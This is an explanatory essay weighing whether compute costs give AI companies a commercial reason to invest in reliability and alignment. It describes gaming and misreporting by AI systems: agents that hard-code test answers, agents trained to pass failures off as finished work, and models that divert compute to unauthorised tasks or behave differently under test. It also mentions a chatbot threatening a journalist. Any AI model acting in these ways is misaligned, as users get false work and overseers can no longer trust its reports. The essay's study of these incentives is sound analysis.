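# Whether the cost of computing makes reliability and alignment commercially necessary for AI products

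## What AI products cost to run, and the argument from cost to alignment

An AI product costs a great deal to build, and every use adds to the cost, even when the answer is useless. Some writers conclude that companies must invest in reliability (roughly, systems that work consistently) and alignment (roughly, systems that pursue what people want of them) to make money, whatever the companies think about safety. Others reply that customers pay only for the reliability they can see, or that pressure on costs leads companies to cut safety work. If the first group is right, the profit motive would lead companies to do some of the work that many people expect them to do only because of regulation or conscience.

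### Training and inference

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A company pays for training, which produces the model, before it has sold anything. It then pays for inference, which means running the finished model, each time the model answers a request. Training and inference draw on the same scarce capacity. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, schedules its training around peak hours to save money.

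"Training" in company accounts usually covers far more than the run that produces a named model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending, respectively.

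Inference, the computation a model does to produce an answer, sets AI apart from ordinary software. Blockworks' *Is zero-marginal-cost tech no more?* compares a cinema with Netflix. A cinema sells about 200 seats per showing and needs a building and staff for each one, while Netflix sends the same video to its first customer and its millionth at basically the same operating cost. An AI product is partly like the cinema, because a model has to compute every answer afresh, whereas people can run copies of a finished spreadsheet program. The model produces text in tokens, each about a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each new token, chips do arithmetic with billions of the model's internal numbers, so AI use is usually billed by the token. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, warns that most businesses still plan their AI features as if the cost of an extra use approached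 zero.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry, estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Total spending has still risen because, as Axios noted, usage is growing faster than costs are falling. Some of that growth comes from new users, but much of it comes from products that now use many more tokens for each request.

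### Why reasoning and agents use so many tokens

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. A model may generate several thousand tokens to give the user a two-sentence answer, and every token costs money to produce.

Agents add far more. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, with little human direction. The result of each step is added to the conversation, and the model rereads the whole conversation before choosing its next step. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, explains that token use therefore grows with both the number of steps and the amount of text each step carries forward. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, for a total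 of about 2.5 million. With 100 steps the total passes 10 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens read. Providers, the companies that train models and sell access to them, store the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charge less for reusing it. This is called caching, and it lowers the bill without changing the number of tokens.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models four attempts at each of 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Most of the cost came from what the models read, even with caching on. The models in that study are no longer the newest, but demand for agents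 has kept growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

### Where the money went in 2025

Few AI companies have published full accounts, so outsiders estimate their costs from partial figures. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue, a projected loss of $5.2 billion, $4.1 billion in training costs and a 40% gross margin. The revenue and loss imply expenses of $9.7 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which here is chiefly inference, so a 40% margin implies that inference took the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. Two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending, so their costs can be compared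 with Anthropic's.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative", since second-hand reports leave the accounting methods unclear. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, which was leaked after the estimates were made and showed nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and $7.33 billion spent on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, which is close to the draft's figure. Total operating expenses in the draft were much higher, at $12.65 billion. Epoch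 AI's measure of loss excludes depreciation, among other things, which may explain some of the gap.

All three companies used more compute for research than for serving customers. Anthropic's balance seems to have shifted further towards research in the first half of 2026, when serving customers took less than a third of its compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). But inference is the part of the bill that rises with each request, including failed ones. It took about 60 cents of every dollar Anthropic earned in 2025, while established business-software companies typically spend around 25 cents of each dollar on serving their customers.

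### Four terms

A constraint is binding if a firm would sell or build more with more of the scarce resource. A resource can be expensive without being a binding constraint. Suppose a provider charges $5 for a job that takes an hour of chip time, and it can rent as many hours as it likes for $2 each. Repeating a failed attempt then costs it $2. If there are no more hours to rent and customers are queuing, the repeat takes an hour that another customer would have paid $5 for, so the same failure costs the provider a $5 sale. The argument from cost is therefore much stronger if compute is a binding constraint than if it is merely expensive.

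Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly, across repeated tries and small changes in the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a wider definition, borrowed from fields such as aviation, that also covers whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail and how bad the results are when it does. Average accuracy does not capture much of this. One measure of consistency is the chance that a system succeeds on every one of several tries at the same task. If a system fails at random one time in ten, its chance of succeeding on all eight of eight tries is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. A system that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has the same average accuracy, but it passes all eight tries on 90% of tasks. A business can plan around the second system's failures, for instance by giving the tasks it never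 solves to a person.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. The computer scientist Paul Christiano distinguished this from ability in a 2019 talk, quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, contrasting an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" with one that is "competent or intelligent". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly has separate headings for defining a system's purpose and for checking that the system works as specified. Developers and users can intend things that are bad for everyone else, so a system that follows their wishes perfectly may still harm society. Alignment with the interests of society is a separate and more demanding standard.

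Reliability and alignment can each occur without the other. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent writes code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, so the tests pass on every run, however the user words the request. The agent is perfectly reliable by the user's measure, but it is misaligned because the user wanted a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

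The runs that Bai and colleagues recorded are a plausible example of a system that is aligned but unreliable. The same model could use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a problem as on another. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files but were not right more often. The simplest interpretation is that they were trying to make the repair they had been asked for, but went about it badly. Such an agent would gain little from better aims but might gain a lot from better judgement about when to stop.

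An alignment tax is the performance, time or compute that a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the researcher Jan Leike, separates worse performance, the expense of the work itself (researchers' time, compute, payments to people who rate the model's answers) and the delay before release. The distinction is useful because a method can have a low tax of one kind and a ruinous tax of another. For example, a few weeks' delay may matter more to a company racing its competitors than a few million dollars. The tax can also be negative, when alignment work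 saves or earns more than it costs. The argument from cost amounts to a claim that the tax on commercial AI products is negative, and by enough that companies can't ignore it.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Compute is scarce enough to limit what AI companies can sell.
2. Failures waste a large share of that compute.
3. Alignment work is the cheapest way to prevent those failures.
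4. The alignment that pays is the alignment that safety needs.

Scarce computing capacity raises the cost of a failure, as in the example of the $2 hour and the $5 sale. The total cost depends on how often systems fail and how much compute they use when they do. If a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 inference had gone on failed attempts (an invented figure, for scale), preventing them would have saved about $540 million and raised its gross margin from 40% to 52%, provided revenue had stayed the same. But revenue might have fallen, because customers who pay by the token pay for failed attempts too. Much of the cost of failure therefore falls first on the deployer, the business that builds a provider's model into its own product or work. The provider loses money when customers leave, or when failed jobs take up capacity that other customers would have paid for. The cost of a finished task also includes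 whatever the buyer spends on checking it.

A company whose agent fails too often can train it to follow the user's intentions more closely. It can also run the task several times and keep the best result, have a person or a second program check the output, switch to a cheaper model so that failures cost less, or stop offering the jobs that go wrong. The claim about remedies holds only if alignment costs less than all of these alternatives. Alignment also has to target the right failures, since some occur because the system pursues the wrong goal and others because it isn't good enough at pursuing the right one.

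Only the last claim concerns safety. Wasted compute comes mostly from frequent, mundane failures, such as an agent repeatedly failing to fix a bug, while safety researchers worry most about rare and severe ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this spread as common among agents, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. The argument supports a conclusion about safety only if the work that reduces everyday failures also reduces catastrophic ones. Otherwise, companies would have no commercial reason to pay for alignment beyond what lowers their computing bill.

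### Profitable and necessary

Even if all four claims hold, alignment work may be profitable without being commercially necessary. It is profitable if a firm earns more with it than without it, and necessary only if the firm can't survive without it. Suppose a deployer makes $10 million a year, and $1 million of alignment work would cut its annual computing bill by $3 million. The work would raise its profit to $12 million, but the firm could survive without it. If the firm were instead losing $1 million a year, the same work would turn that loss into a $1 million profit. The work would then be necessary, unless some other saving could close the gap.

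Competition can make an optional saving necessary. If rivals make the saving and lower their prices, a firm that hasn't done the same work may lose its $10 million. This takes time, and it happens only if rivals do the work and customers switch to whoever is cheapest.

A company's survival also depends on whether someone will cover its losses. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion, according to the draft figures that Dina relays, and it ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about two and a half more years of losses at that rate. A company with that much backing can pass up a profitable saving for quite a while before it suffers in the market.

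## The case that alignment pays for itself

Some people think that ordinary business will produce aligned AI without any special effort on safety. They often call this "alignment by default", but the phrase covers claims of very different strength, and its technical sense has little to do with business. *Alignment by default*, an essay on a forum for alignment researchers, considers whether a system that learns from vast amounts of unlabelled data might pick up human values, and gives this about a 10% chance of working. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues much more confidently that alignment with what people intend "is basically happening", because today's models turn out to be nice and somewhat naive, though it admits some doubt.

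A discussion on AI safety forums splits the idea into three theses. The first is that ordinary training techniques are enough. The market thesis is that those techniques fall short, but companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products solve alignment as a by-product. The government thesis is that markets fall short too, but familiar tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits close the gap. The person who proposed the split gave rough odds of 15% to the first thesis, 30% to the market thesis and 20% to the government thesis, and left 35% for the possibility that the world needs something more unusual. These are one person's guesses. They imply a 45% chance that alignment arrives without government help, so this person takes the market thesis seriously but still thinks markets are more likely than not to fail.

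The market thesis differs slightly from the claim that alignment is commercially necessary. If firms needed alignment to sell advanced AI but nobody knew how to achieve it, they would sell fewer products rather than aligned ones. One version of alignment by default addresses this problem. It holds that the best methods for making an AI capable of understanding and acting on people's wishes are also the best methods for aligning it, so a firm that neglected alignment would have no capable product to sell.

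Most people who expect alignment to pay argue either that customers and governments will refuse AI they can't trust or that alignment techniques make models more useful, and hardly anyone argues from the cost of compute.

### Refusing what people can't trust

Belfield (2023) argued in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* that a company makes no money from a model it has had to take down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after release, for making racist and inflammatory statements. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, when the model had confidently cited academic papers that didn't exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT stayed online and grew to more than 100 million users. OpenAI also spent six months on safety work while developing GPT-4, and reported that the new model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content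 and 40% more likely to give factual responses.

The withdrawals are good evidence that some failures can end a product, but companies can sometimes respond more cheaply. In another of Belfield's examples, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened the same journalist. Microsoft kept the chatbot online and limited the number of messages in a conversation. It is also hard to know how much safety contributed to ChatGPT's success, since Belfield also mentions its interface and word of mouth.

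Belfield mainly recommended that other companies copy four steps OpenAI had taken with GPT-4: remove toxic material from the training data, train the model on human and automated judgements of its answers, offer access through the company's own servers so that it can filter what goes in and out, and pay for moderation. Only the first two change what the model tends to do. The other two catch bad behaviour from models and users, so a company could adopt them without aligning its model any better.

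Customers have a more direct reason to want alignment than to want a supplier with a good environmental record. The environmental record doesn't change the goods they receive, but an aligned agent does work that is closer to what they asked for. Some people therefore predict that customers and the law will shape the values of future AI systems more than developers' own convictions will. Companies that ignore their customers usually lose them to competitors, and all companies have to obey the law. People who hold this view expect AI to improve gradually, with no single moment at which one team builds the first general AI and fixes its values. They accept that high training costs may leave the industry with a few dominant firms, which would weaken competition.

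That forecast assumes somebody solves the technical problem of alignment. It is about whose wishes a controllable AI would follow, and gives no reason to think the market would make AI controllable. Its advice is to worry less about the character of AI executives and more about market structure and law.

A bolder argument is meant for people who mainly want their company or country to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Current alignment methods rely on people judging what a model produces. Once models are more capable than their supervisors, people won't be able to judge some of that work, such as 100,000 lines of very complicated code. A company will then struggle to show that its system is safe. Governments, boards, journalists and the public will become frightened, much as they did in the first months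 of covid, and they won't let anyone release a system that experts think has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. In that case alignment would become the limiting factor in selling advanced AI, however many chips were available.

The argument works even if this outcome is far from certain. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model, and there is an even chance that the authorities will first demand convincing evidence of alignment. If only one method could supply that evidence, it would be worth up to $5 billion to the company before the authorities decided. People who make this argument recommend that companies invest much more in alignment methods that would still work on systems more capable than humans. They expect the public response to be intense but clumsy, and concede that it might achieve nothing.

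Distrust makes alignment necessary only if customers notice misalignment and are willing to switch supplier or go without. The lost sales must also be more than the company can bear, with no cheap fix like Microsoft's message limit. The version about public permission holds only if authorities can block a release and won't accept weaker assurances. The company's income must also depend on release, since a firm that could profit from using a powerful model privately would have less reason to seek permission.

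### Making models more useful

The usual example of alignment work that improves a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless, so the same training can make the model more helpful and less harmful.

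*The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on this example, arguing that some systems already have a negative alignment tax, meaning that their alignment properties make them more capable. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which found that alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) less capable. The essay also points out that the finished GPT-4 is far more useful than GPT-4-base, the version without alignment training.

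The Anthropic result is more informative than the GPT-4 comparison because it suggests that the alignment tax can turn from a loss into a gain as models grow. The GPT-4 comparison shows that the extra training as a whole was worthwhile, but that training taught the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A commenter on the essay suspected that raters told to reward only helpfulness would have produced a model at least as capable. If so, using RLHF to teach models to refuse harmful requests may still make them slightly less capable.

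The essay's other main example is process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning and not just for the final answer. The essay treats OpenAI's o1 models as strong evidence that this helps with both capability and alignment on problems with several steps, citing a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It also reports its own survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. The survey is some evidence of opinion in the field, but a researcher could disagree with that statement and still expect most alignment work to cost money.

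The essay argues that all the key labs have adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they couldn't compete without it rather than out of heartfelt concern about extinction. That seems right for RLHF, which has become a standard part of making a chatbot. But it doesn't show that the next alignment technique will be equally indispensable, and the essay calls its general idea "fairly speculative and optimistic". It recommends looking for neglected techniques that have the same double benefit.

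*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) makes the more modest argument that some alignment costs almost nothing. It considers the old thought experiment of an AI that kills everyone so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No customer today would pay for a system that plans billions of years ahead, so a developer would lose no sales by training a model to plan over much shorter periods. The essay adds that even a small alignment tax would ruin a firm only in a very efficient market, and that the early market for AGI will probably be inefficient. This is a reason to think that firms can afford alignment, but it gives them no reason to buy it, and an inefficient market would also be slow to penalize firms that didn't.

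People who look for a business case also talk about "alignment windfalls", which are investments that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to raise its profits within the next 3 to 12 months. This is a stricter commercial test than the essay's negative tax, because a technique could make a model more capable and still cost more than customers would pay for the improvement within a year. Interpretability tools, which let researchers examine what happens inside a model, might qualify because they can help detect deception and also help engineers find ordinary faults.

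Another proposed windfall is factored cognition, breaking a problem into small steps that separate models can solve and people can check. The company Elicit builds its AI research assistant this way. Its users stake their reputations on the claims they take from it, so they are paying partly for a transparent process. The example is persuasive for research tools, where customers pay mainly for accuracy, but customers of many other AI products care less about how the system reached its answer.

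Advocates of windfalls think that several kinds of alignment work probably cost more than they earn in the short run, including work on behaviour in unfamiliar situations and on preventing AI systems from seeking power. They also think that companies miss some windfalls. Startups plan over short periods and tend to keep useful discoveries secret, so a profitable alignment method can remain unknown to most of the firms that would benefit. The advocates therefore recommend finding and publicising such methods, and using regulation and public awareness to make more alignment methods profitable.

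*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* is an essay by AE Studio, a company that does the kind of neglected alignment research it wants others to fund. The company thinks it plausible that aligned AI will become "the competitive choice" once reliable and trustworthy decisions bring in real revenue. It compares alignment to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable energy in 2015 because its costs were lower and more stable.

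The comparison with solar power is a good one, but it supports public funding more than it supports leaving alignment to the market. Solar power became cheap after decades of deliberate research and government support, so AE Studio recommends government programmes for risky alignment research. If alignment were already profitable enough, companies would need less help. AE Studio also concedes that the methods it describes are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

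Alignment that improves a product is commercially necessary if customers won't accept a model without the improvement and no other method provides it as cheaply. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that spending on alignment is still a tax if a lab could gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. RLHF probably passed that test for chatbots, but each new technique would have to pass it too, against larger models, better data and every other use of a lab's budget.

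### Freeing scarce compute

The argument from compute appears in the literature mostly in fragments. One comes from *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, which describes a method of correcting a model's answers as "an efficiency gain rather than a cost", because one well-trained critic can improve many systems without anyone retraining them. The essay also cites Shepherd, a critic model with 7 billion parameters whose feedback human evaluators and GPT-4 preferred to that of much larger models. Using such a small critic could save compute, but the essay is mainly about getting better answers.

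In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the model learns to fool the scoring program, which is called reward hacking, training makes it better at doing so, and the company has paid for training it didn't want. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of reward hacking, partly because it is one of the bottlenecks in expanding this kind of training. It gives this incentive as a reason safety researchers might not need to work on the problem, but recommends that more of them do so anyway, since companies may settle for quick fixes that are poor for long-term safety.

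The closest thing to a formal argument is an economic model by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, imagines firms that hand a fixed amount of computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. It values the firm's profit, but also the score it gets from the diverted work. In a simplified form, the agent chooses the diverted amount *b* to maximise

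m × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

where *A* is total capacity, Π is the profit from the capacity left for useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for accidents that hurt the whole economy. The constants ψ and b₀ set how strongly the agent is drawn to diversion and how quickly the attraction fades. The agent stops diverting when another unit of useful compute adds as much to expected profit as another unit of diversion adds to its score, or when

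m × (profit from one more unit of useful compute) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Some invented numbers show how scarcity matters. Let ψ be 30, b₀ be 10 and *m* be 1. The agent diverts 20 units if one more unit of useful compute brings a profit of 1, but only 10 if that profit rises to 1.5. Pinter's main result is that market prices can produce such a rise. When agents across the economy divert a lot of capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

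Accidents weaken the effect. If there is a 20% chance of an event that destroys half of all output, *m* falls to 0.9, useful work is worth less to the agent, and diversion goes back up from 10 units to about 12. In the full model, more diversion also makes the accident more likely, so an economy can get stuck with a lot of diversion and a high risk of accidents. Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic values, and their central answers, which are informed guesses, implied little diversion for now.

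Pinter's theory shows that scarce compute can limit the harm from misaligned agents, but the pressure acts on the agents, and only because they care somewhat about profit. In the basic model, owners can't influence alignment. An extension lets them pay for verification, which reduces the agents' incentive to divert resources. Some of that benefit disappears when every firm verifies more, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. The model also excludes honest failures, such as an agent trying and failing to fix a bug, because they don't divert resources.

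A full argument from compute would have to be about the firm that sells the AI product. Suppose a provider has 1,000 chip-hours a day at $2 each, every attempt at a task takes one chip-hour, and 60% of attempts succeed. Customers pay $5 for each finished task and nothing for failures. The provider finishes 600 tasks a day, at a computing cost of $3.33 each. If better alignment raised the success rate to 75%, it would finish 750 tasks with the same chips, at $2.67 each. Without the improvement, it would need 1,250 chip-hours to finish 750 tasks, and it might not be able to get the extra 250 when chips are scarce.

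Alignment work uses compute too, but in this example it could take up to a fifth of the provider's capacity before the gain disappeared. The case also gets stronger as the product grows, because a company pays for most of the alignment training once, while the savings recur with every task. This is the best reason to think that the rapid growth in agent use favours alignment, even if token prices keep falling.

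Competition could then make the saving necessary. If rivals reached a 75% success rate and cut their price to $3, a provider still at 60% would lose 33 cents on every completed task. It would have to cut its costs or find someone to cover the losses. Better alignment would be one way to cut costs if enough of the failures came from agents pursuing the wrong thing. But if the provider could spot failing attempts halfway through and stop them at no extra cost, it could save as much without improving alignment. The average attempt would take 0.8 hours instead of one, and the provider would again finish 750 tasks a day at $2.67 each.

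## The case that commercial pressure falls short of alignment or works against it

Customers pay for the tasks they accept as finished. A provider whose chips can run 1,000 tasks a day would sell 750 instead of 600 if it raised its agent's success rate from 60% to 75%. If the rate stayed at 60%, the provider could still sell 750 by training the agent to make 150 of its 400 daily failures look like finished work. Its computing cost per sale would fall just as far, and customers would discover the faults later or never.

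People who doubt that the market will produce alignment make two separate claims. One is that customers pay only for behaviour they can see, so companies neglect the rest. The other is that competition and high costs lead companies to cut safety work they would otherwise have done. Better information could help with the first problem by letting buyers reward the safer product, but it wouldn't slow down a company that already knows the risks and fears being second to market.

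### What customers can see

Some replies to the business case, posted on AI safety forums, argue that a company has strong commercial reasons to make its product seem to do what users want, but weaker reasons to make sure that it really does, or that it still would if it became much more capable. On this view, companies will work hard to avoid another episode like the Bing chatbot's threats to a journalist, because everyone could see what had gone wrong. They will put much less effort into preventing deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only as long as good behaviour serves some other aim.

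These critics conclude that people who care about safety should work on problems that aren't profitable to solve, because companies will pay for profitable research anyway. They also fear that success with visible problems will mislead people. A company might train a chatbot with human feedback until it stops producing alarming answers, then conclude that it is safe. If that training doesn't carry over to more powerful systems, the chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence of how those systems will behave.

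Some failures are hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose an agent does jobs worth $50 each to a business, but once in 10,000 jobs makes a mistake that costs $1 million, such as destroying a customer database. The expected damage is $100 a job, so the business would be better off without the agent. But if the business tries it on 1,000 jobs, there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong. It would need about 30,000 jobs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. A rival agent that made the mistake a tenth as often would be worth $90 more per job, but after 1,000 jobs each, probably neither agent would have made it.

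When buyers can't tell which agent is safer, the maker of the safer one struggles to charge more for it. If the extra safety costs $20 a job, a maker that skips the work can charge the same price and keep the $20. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade, where owners of good cars stop selling because buyers will pay only what an average car is worth.

Other failures stay hidden however often they happen. A program with a security hole can pass every test its buyer runs, and the buyer counts it as a success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A buyer who tests such a model may learn only how it behaves in tests.

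The same assessment describes a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A buyer who compared the scores and chatted with each model could easily have chosen the warmer, less reliable one.

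Providers can see far more than any single customer. If a provider's customers run 10 million jobs between them, a one-in-10,000 mistake happens about 1,000 times, and the provider is likely to hear of it. But developers keep much of what they know to themselves, including their models' results on internal tests and the safety problems that came up during development. They have some good reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets, but it leaves buyers unable to reward the company with the better record.

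Optimists reply that buyers learn from failures. People learned to check a chatbot's citations after Galactica invented some, and a public register of incidents could help buyers learn about rarer faults. A register covering 10 million jobs would reveal a mistake that a business with 1,000 jobs would probably miss. Buyers could also learn from standards and audits about faults they can't find themselves. Several governments have introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, though Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to know how useful these will be.

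A second reply is that governments and a frightened public would block a dangerous model, whether or not ordinary customers could see the danger. Some people who find this plausible also recognize that policymakers might listen to the wrong experts, or hear about the power of AI and want more of it. Rules about developing a model would be harder to pass than rules about releasing one, and society may eventually need both.

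Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on something outside the market. A company that aligns its model because a regulator would otherwise block it is responding to a commercial incentive that comes from the law and has little to do with the price of compute.

The visibility argument would be much weaker if training against visible failures reliably removed hidden ones too. Researchers could test this by training a model only against faults that ordinary users notice, then examining it in ways users can't, for instance with expert security reviews or tests disguised as real work. If hidden faults fell as fast as visible ones, customers would get the hidden improvement without paying extra for it. The argument would also be weaker if many buyers paid more for a model because an independent auditor had found fewer hidden faults in it.

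### Harm to people outside the sale

Even when customers can see a failure, they may have no reason to pay to prevent it if the harm falls on other people. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. Such a system gives its user what they asked for, so it is aligned with the user by the ordinary commercial standard, but it harms a victim who had no part in the sale.

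The same problem can make a company turn down safety work that would save society far more than it costs. Suppose $100,000 of work would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, five times the cost of the work. If lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50,000, which is less than the work costs. The company would profit from the work only if it expected to bear more than a fifth of the damage.

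Liability law can make a company bear more of the cost of the harm it causes. But companies have the least incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Victims of such harms also have trouble winning in court. Ten million people who lose a dollar each seldom sue. If damage appears ten years later, the company may no longer exist. After an accident with an AI agent, the provider, the deployer and the user can each blame the others, and outsiders may not be able to trace the harm to a particular design choice. Liability is therefore likely to work best for sudden, traceable accidents, which are also the ones most likely to drive customers away. It also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

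The law can still help. In the $50 million example, raising the company's share of the damage from 10% to 25% would be enough to change its decision, even though others would still bear most of the damage. It would count against the worry about externalities if there were evidence that companies regularly pay to prevent harm to outsiders where they face little legal or public pressure. Such evidence would also suggest that something besides profit was guiding them.

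### When checking costs more than the work

Companies might do too little to make AI reliable and aligned, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes how growing use of AI could make this problem steadily worse. Its central idea is that the cost of getting an agent to do a task keeps falling while the cost of having a person check the result does not, which gives companies a reason to use unchecked work.

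The core version of their model arranges all tasks by difficulty, *i*, from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest. The cost of having an agent do a task is

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

where *K* is the amount of compute, adjusted for the knowledge available to the agent. A company hands the task to an agent if this cost is below *w*, the wage of a person. The cost of having a person check the result is

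cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *t* is how long a mistake takes to come to light and *S* is the stock of human experience. A programming error can show up within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Experienced people can often spot trouble sooner, so more experience lowers the cost. A company pays for checking if the cost is below *B*, the most it is willing to spend. The two decisions divide tasks into four groups.

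| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

An example with invented values shows how the runaway risk zone grows. Let the wage and the stock of experience both be 1, let the checking budget be 0.5, and let mistakes take longer to appear in harder tasks, so that *t* equals *i*. People can check the easier half of all tasks. With compute at 0.4, agents do the easiest 40% of tasks, and people can check them all. If compute doubles to 0.8, agents do 80% of tasks, but people can still check only 50%, so 30% go unchecked. A company has no reason to stop at 50%, because an agent still costs less than a person for each extra task and much of the risk falls on someone else.

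Catalini and colleagues expect the stock of experience to shrink as well. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so companies that automate junior jobs end up with fewer people who can check the agents' work. When experts correct an agent, they also produce training data that makes their own work easier to automate. If experience falls from 1 to 0.8 in the example, people can check only 40% of tasks. Agents still do 80%, so half of their work now goes unchecked.

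In the model, alignment also wears away when nobody is checking. It settles at a level between 0 and 1 given by

alignment = *T* / (*T* + *η* × gap)

where *T* is the time people spend steering and checking agents, *η* is how readily the agents drift from what people intended, and the gap is the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can check. With *T* at 0.27 and *η* at 0.1, the loss of experience widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers alignment from 0.90 to about 0.87.

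The damage depends on all of this together:

hidden bad output = (1 − alignment) × (unchecked share of agents' work) × (amount of agents' work)

Of 1,000 units of agents' work, 37.5% is initially unchecked and a tenth of that is misaligned, which makes 37.5 units of hidden bad output. After experience falls, this rises to about 65 units, although the agents are doing no more work. Catalini and colleagues call this output a "Trojan Horse" externality because it looks like genuine output and uses up real resources. One of their examples is a tutoring system that gives students the answers, so they are happier with it but learn less.

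A company spends more on checking when it expects to pay for more of this damage, and only the minimum when it expects to pay for none. In the model, companies also spend less on checking agents that are better aligned, so reduced oversight may offset some of the safety gained from alignment.

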